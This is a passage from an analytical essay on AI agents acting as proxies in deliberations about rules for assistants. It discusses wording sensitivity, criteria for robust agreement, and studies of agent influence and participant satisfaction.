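Real proxies should fall somewhere between the two columns. If ten proxies each accept Rule B with a probability of 60% at temperature 1, the chance of unanimity is 0.6%. A phrase that raises all of them by 2 on the logit scale increases each proxy's probability of accepting to 92% and the chance of unanimity to 42%. If shared wording effects are as large as in the 14-billion-parameter model that Helm and Priebe tested, about 3% of phrasings have at least this much effect, and an organiser who tried 20 phrasings would have a 45% chance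 of finding at least one. This can happen without dishonesty, because someone who keeps redrafting a rule until every proxy accepts it may believe that she is finding a compromise.

At temperature 0, if we ignore effects specific to individual proxies, about 65% of phrasings would make all ten proxies accept and the rest would make all ten reject. Unanimous acceptance therefore doesn't require an unusually favourable phrasing, even though each proxy leans only slightly towards acceptance.

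Adding proxies doesn't help much. If the votes of any two proxies under a randomly chosen wording have a correlation of r, then n votes under one wording are as informative about the average acceptance rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. With r at 0.3, ten proxies count as 2.7 and a thousand count as 3.3. Giving each proxy a different wording would make their errors more independent, but the proxies would then be accepting different texts, and the organiser would have to be sure that the texts mean the same thing.

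### Agreements that survive rewording

The obvious remedy is to count only what every party accepts however the organiser presents it. A robust agreement consists of the terms that every party accepts under all irrelevant variations. In the notation of the earlier test for determinacy, with V for the set of irrelevant variations and θ for the required acceptance rate, it is the set of rules x for which

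p_i(x, v) ≥ θ for every party i and every v in V

This requirement rules out unanimous agreement that depends on one phrase. It also has a predictable drawback, because adding a party or a variation can remove rules from the set but never add any.

An agreement that keeps only the rules every proxy steadily accepts may end up with none. Suppose an organiser proposes 20 rules, and each proxy independently has an 80% chance of steadily accepting each one. With ten proxies, a rule survives with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about two rules survive on average, and there is a 10% chance that none does. With 30 proxies, the average falls to 0.02. Proxies that share a model would probably agree more often than this, but some of that agreement would come from the model rather than from the people they represent.

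The rules that survive may be trivial. "An assistant should handle bad medical news with appropriate sensitivity" would probably win steady acceptance from every party, because each can read it as permitting what they already favour. But it wouldn't settle whether the assistant may keep the news from Maria, and it fails the standard in the *Restatement* because it gives nobody a basis for deciding when an assistant has broken it. The easiest way to make an agreement more robust is to make it vaguer, so an organiser should also require the terms to settle a list of specific cases chosen in advance.

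Anthis and colleagues had agents representing invented people, or personas, write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed so quickly that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. Afterwards, the personas found the rule they had most wanted in 90% of the policies from their own groups, but also in 69% of the policies from groups they hadn't belonged to. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Representation evidently made some difference, but most personas would have got what they wanted from a policy written by other people's agents.

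An organiser could reverse the burden and adopt a rule unless some party steadily rejects it. This is closer to Scanlon's theory, although he asks whether a rejection would be reasonable, which a count of votes can't show. Maria's proxy accepts Rule B in 25% to 87% of renderings as the order and wording vary, so it neither steadily accepts nor steadily rejects the rule. It therefore blocks a robust agreement on Rule B, but doesn't prevent its adoption under the reversed burden. The proxy's answers don't determine which burden is right. That should depend on what happens without a rule and who would suffer if the choice were wrong. For Rule B, the patient who asked not to be told and the relatives who need to know would answer those questions differently.

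### Influence inside the discussion

Because everyone agreed so readily on written rules, Anthis and colleagues switched to a task with unavoidable conflict. Groups of five agents divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy, such as limiting government surveillance and paying people for their data. The researchers ran 5,947 of these deliberations and varied several features at random. They measured a persona's influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one it wanted:

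similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |persona's share − group's share|

If Maria wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group chose 25% for each, the differences would add up to 40 and the similarity would be 80. A group that splits the money evenly can therefore score quite well with many people.

Personas had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences as numbers. Telling an agent to exaggerate the numbers helped less than telling it to state them without exaggeration. Agents that spoke later had more influence. So did agents that ran on Claude Opus 5, while those on Mistral Large had the least. Telling agents to argue analytically instead of through stories and emotional appeals had no significant effect.

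The sizes of these effects come from a second set of 6,000 deliberations, which used only Google's Gemini models. The table's figures for message length and cooperativeness apply the fitted trend across the whole range tested.

| Comparison | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Own group's budget, against the budgets of other groups | 6.2 points |
| Messages of 100 words, against 5 words | 3.4 points |
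| Lowest cooperativeness, against highest | 3.1 points |
| Preferences stated as numbers, against no numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth, against first | 1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.3 points |

The first row shows the benefit of having an agent in the discussion. Writing long messages instead of very short ones adds more than half as much. These effects are small on a 100-point scale but large compared with the benefit of representation, and speaking order and the choice of model don't affect whether Maria's priorities are good.

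An organiser can remove some of the unwanted variation by rotating the speaking order, limiting message length and running every proxy on each model in turn. Cooperativeness is harder to deal with because how stubborn a proxy should be depends partly on the person it represents. If Maria cares a great deal about privacy, she might reasonably want a proxy that won't compromise easily. Anthis and colleagues accept that detailed or assertive views could justify such behaviour, but they warn that people could manipulate the process once they learn that instructing a proxy this way works.

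### Fair procedures and faithful proxies

Anthis and colleagues then tested the process with 746 people in the United States. Each participant went through three versions in random order, on randomly drawn topics. In one, the person discussed a budget with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the person and took part in the discussion on their behalf. In the third, an AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone.

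Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Their ratings of procedural fairness didn't differ significantly between direct discussion and representation by an agent, and both scored higher than the single AI. In the study's headline figures, agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire, but the standardised differences from the direct comparison of the three processes imply 58%.

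These results are encouraging, and perceived fairness matters for its own sake. People often have to live with decisions they would not have chosen, and they have less cause to complain if they were treated decently in the process. But the ratings don't show whether the position presented in the discussion was the participant's own.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. But each person saw only one run with each process. Someone whose agent took a plausible position could not tell whether a rewording or another random draw would have produced a different one. Maria might approve a sensible defence of Rule B from her proxy, then also approve a sensible attack on it. This is a realistic worry because many people in the choice blindness experiments defended altered records of their own answers.

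Participants also changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points between the surveys before and after an agent represented them. The study had no comparison group that answered both surveys without an agent, so some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency. But a person who approves the result afterwards may be judging it by preferences that the process helped to form. She may have really changed her mind, in which case the agent faithfully represented a view she no longer holds.

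Satisfaction does not seem to depend much on accuracy either. Participants' judgments of how accurately their agents had represented them explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between agents and direct discussion. People with more experience of AI and more positive attitudes towards it were more satisfied with all three processes.

A better test would show participants two discussions, one with an agent built from their own interview and one with an agent built from somebody else's, without saying which was theirs. If people rated both as equally fair and accurate, their approval would be evidence about the procedure and not about the proxy. The organiser should also run each person's own agent several times and ask about the runs that reached different conclusions. If Maria approves a run in which her proxy accepts Rule B and another in which it rejects the rule, the organiser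 still doesn't know what she would agree to.
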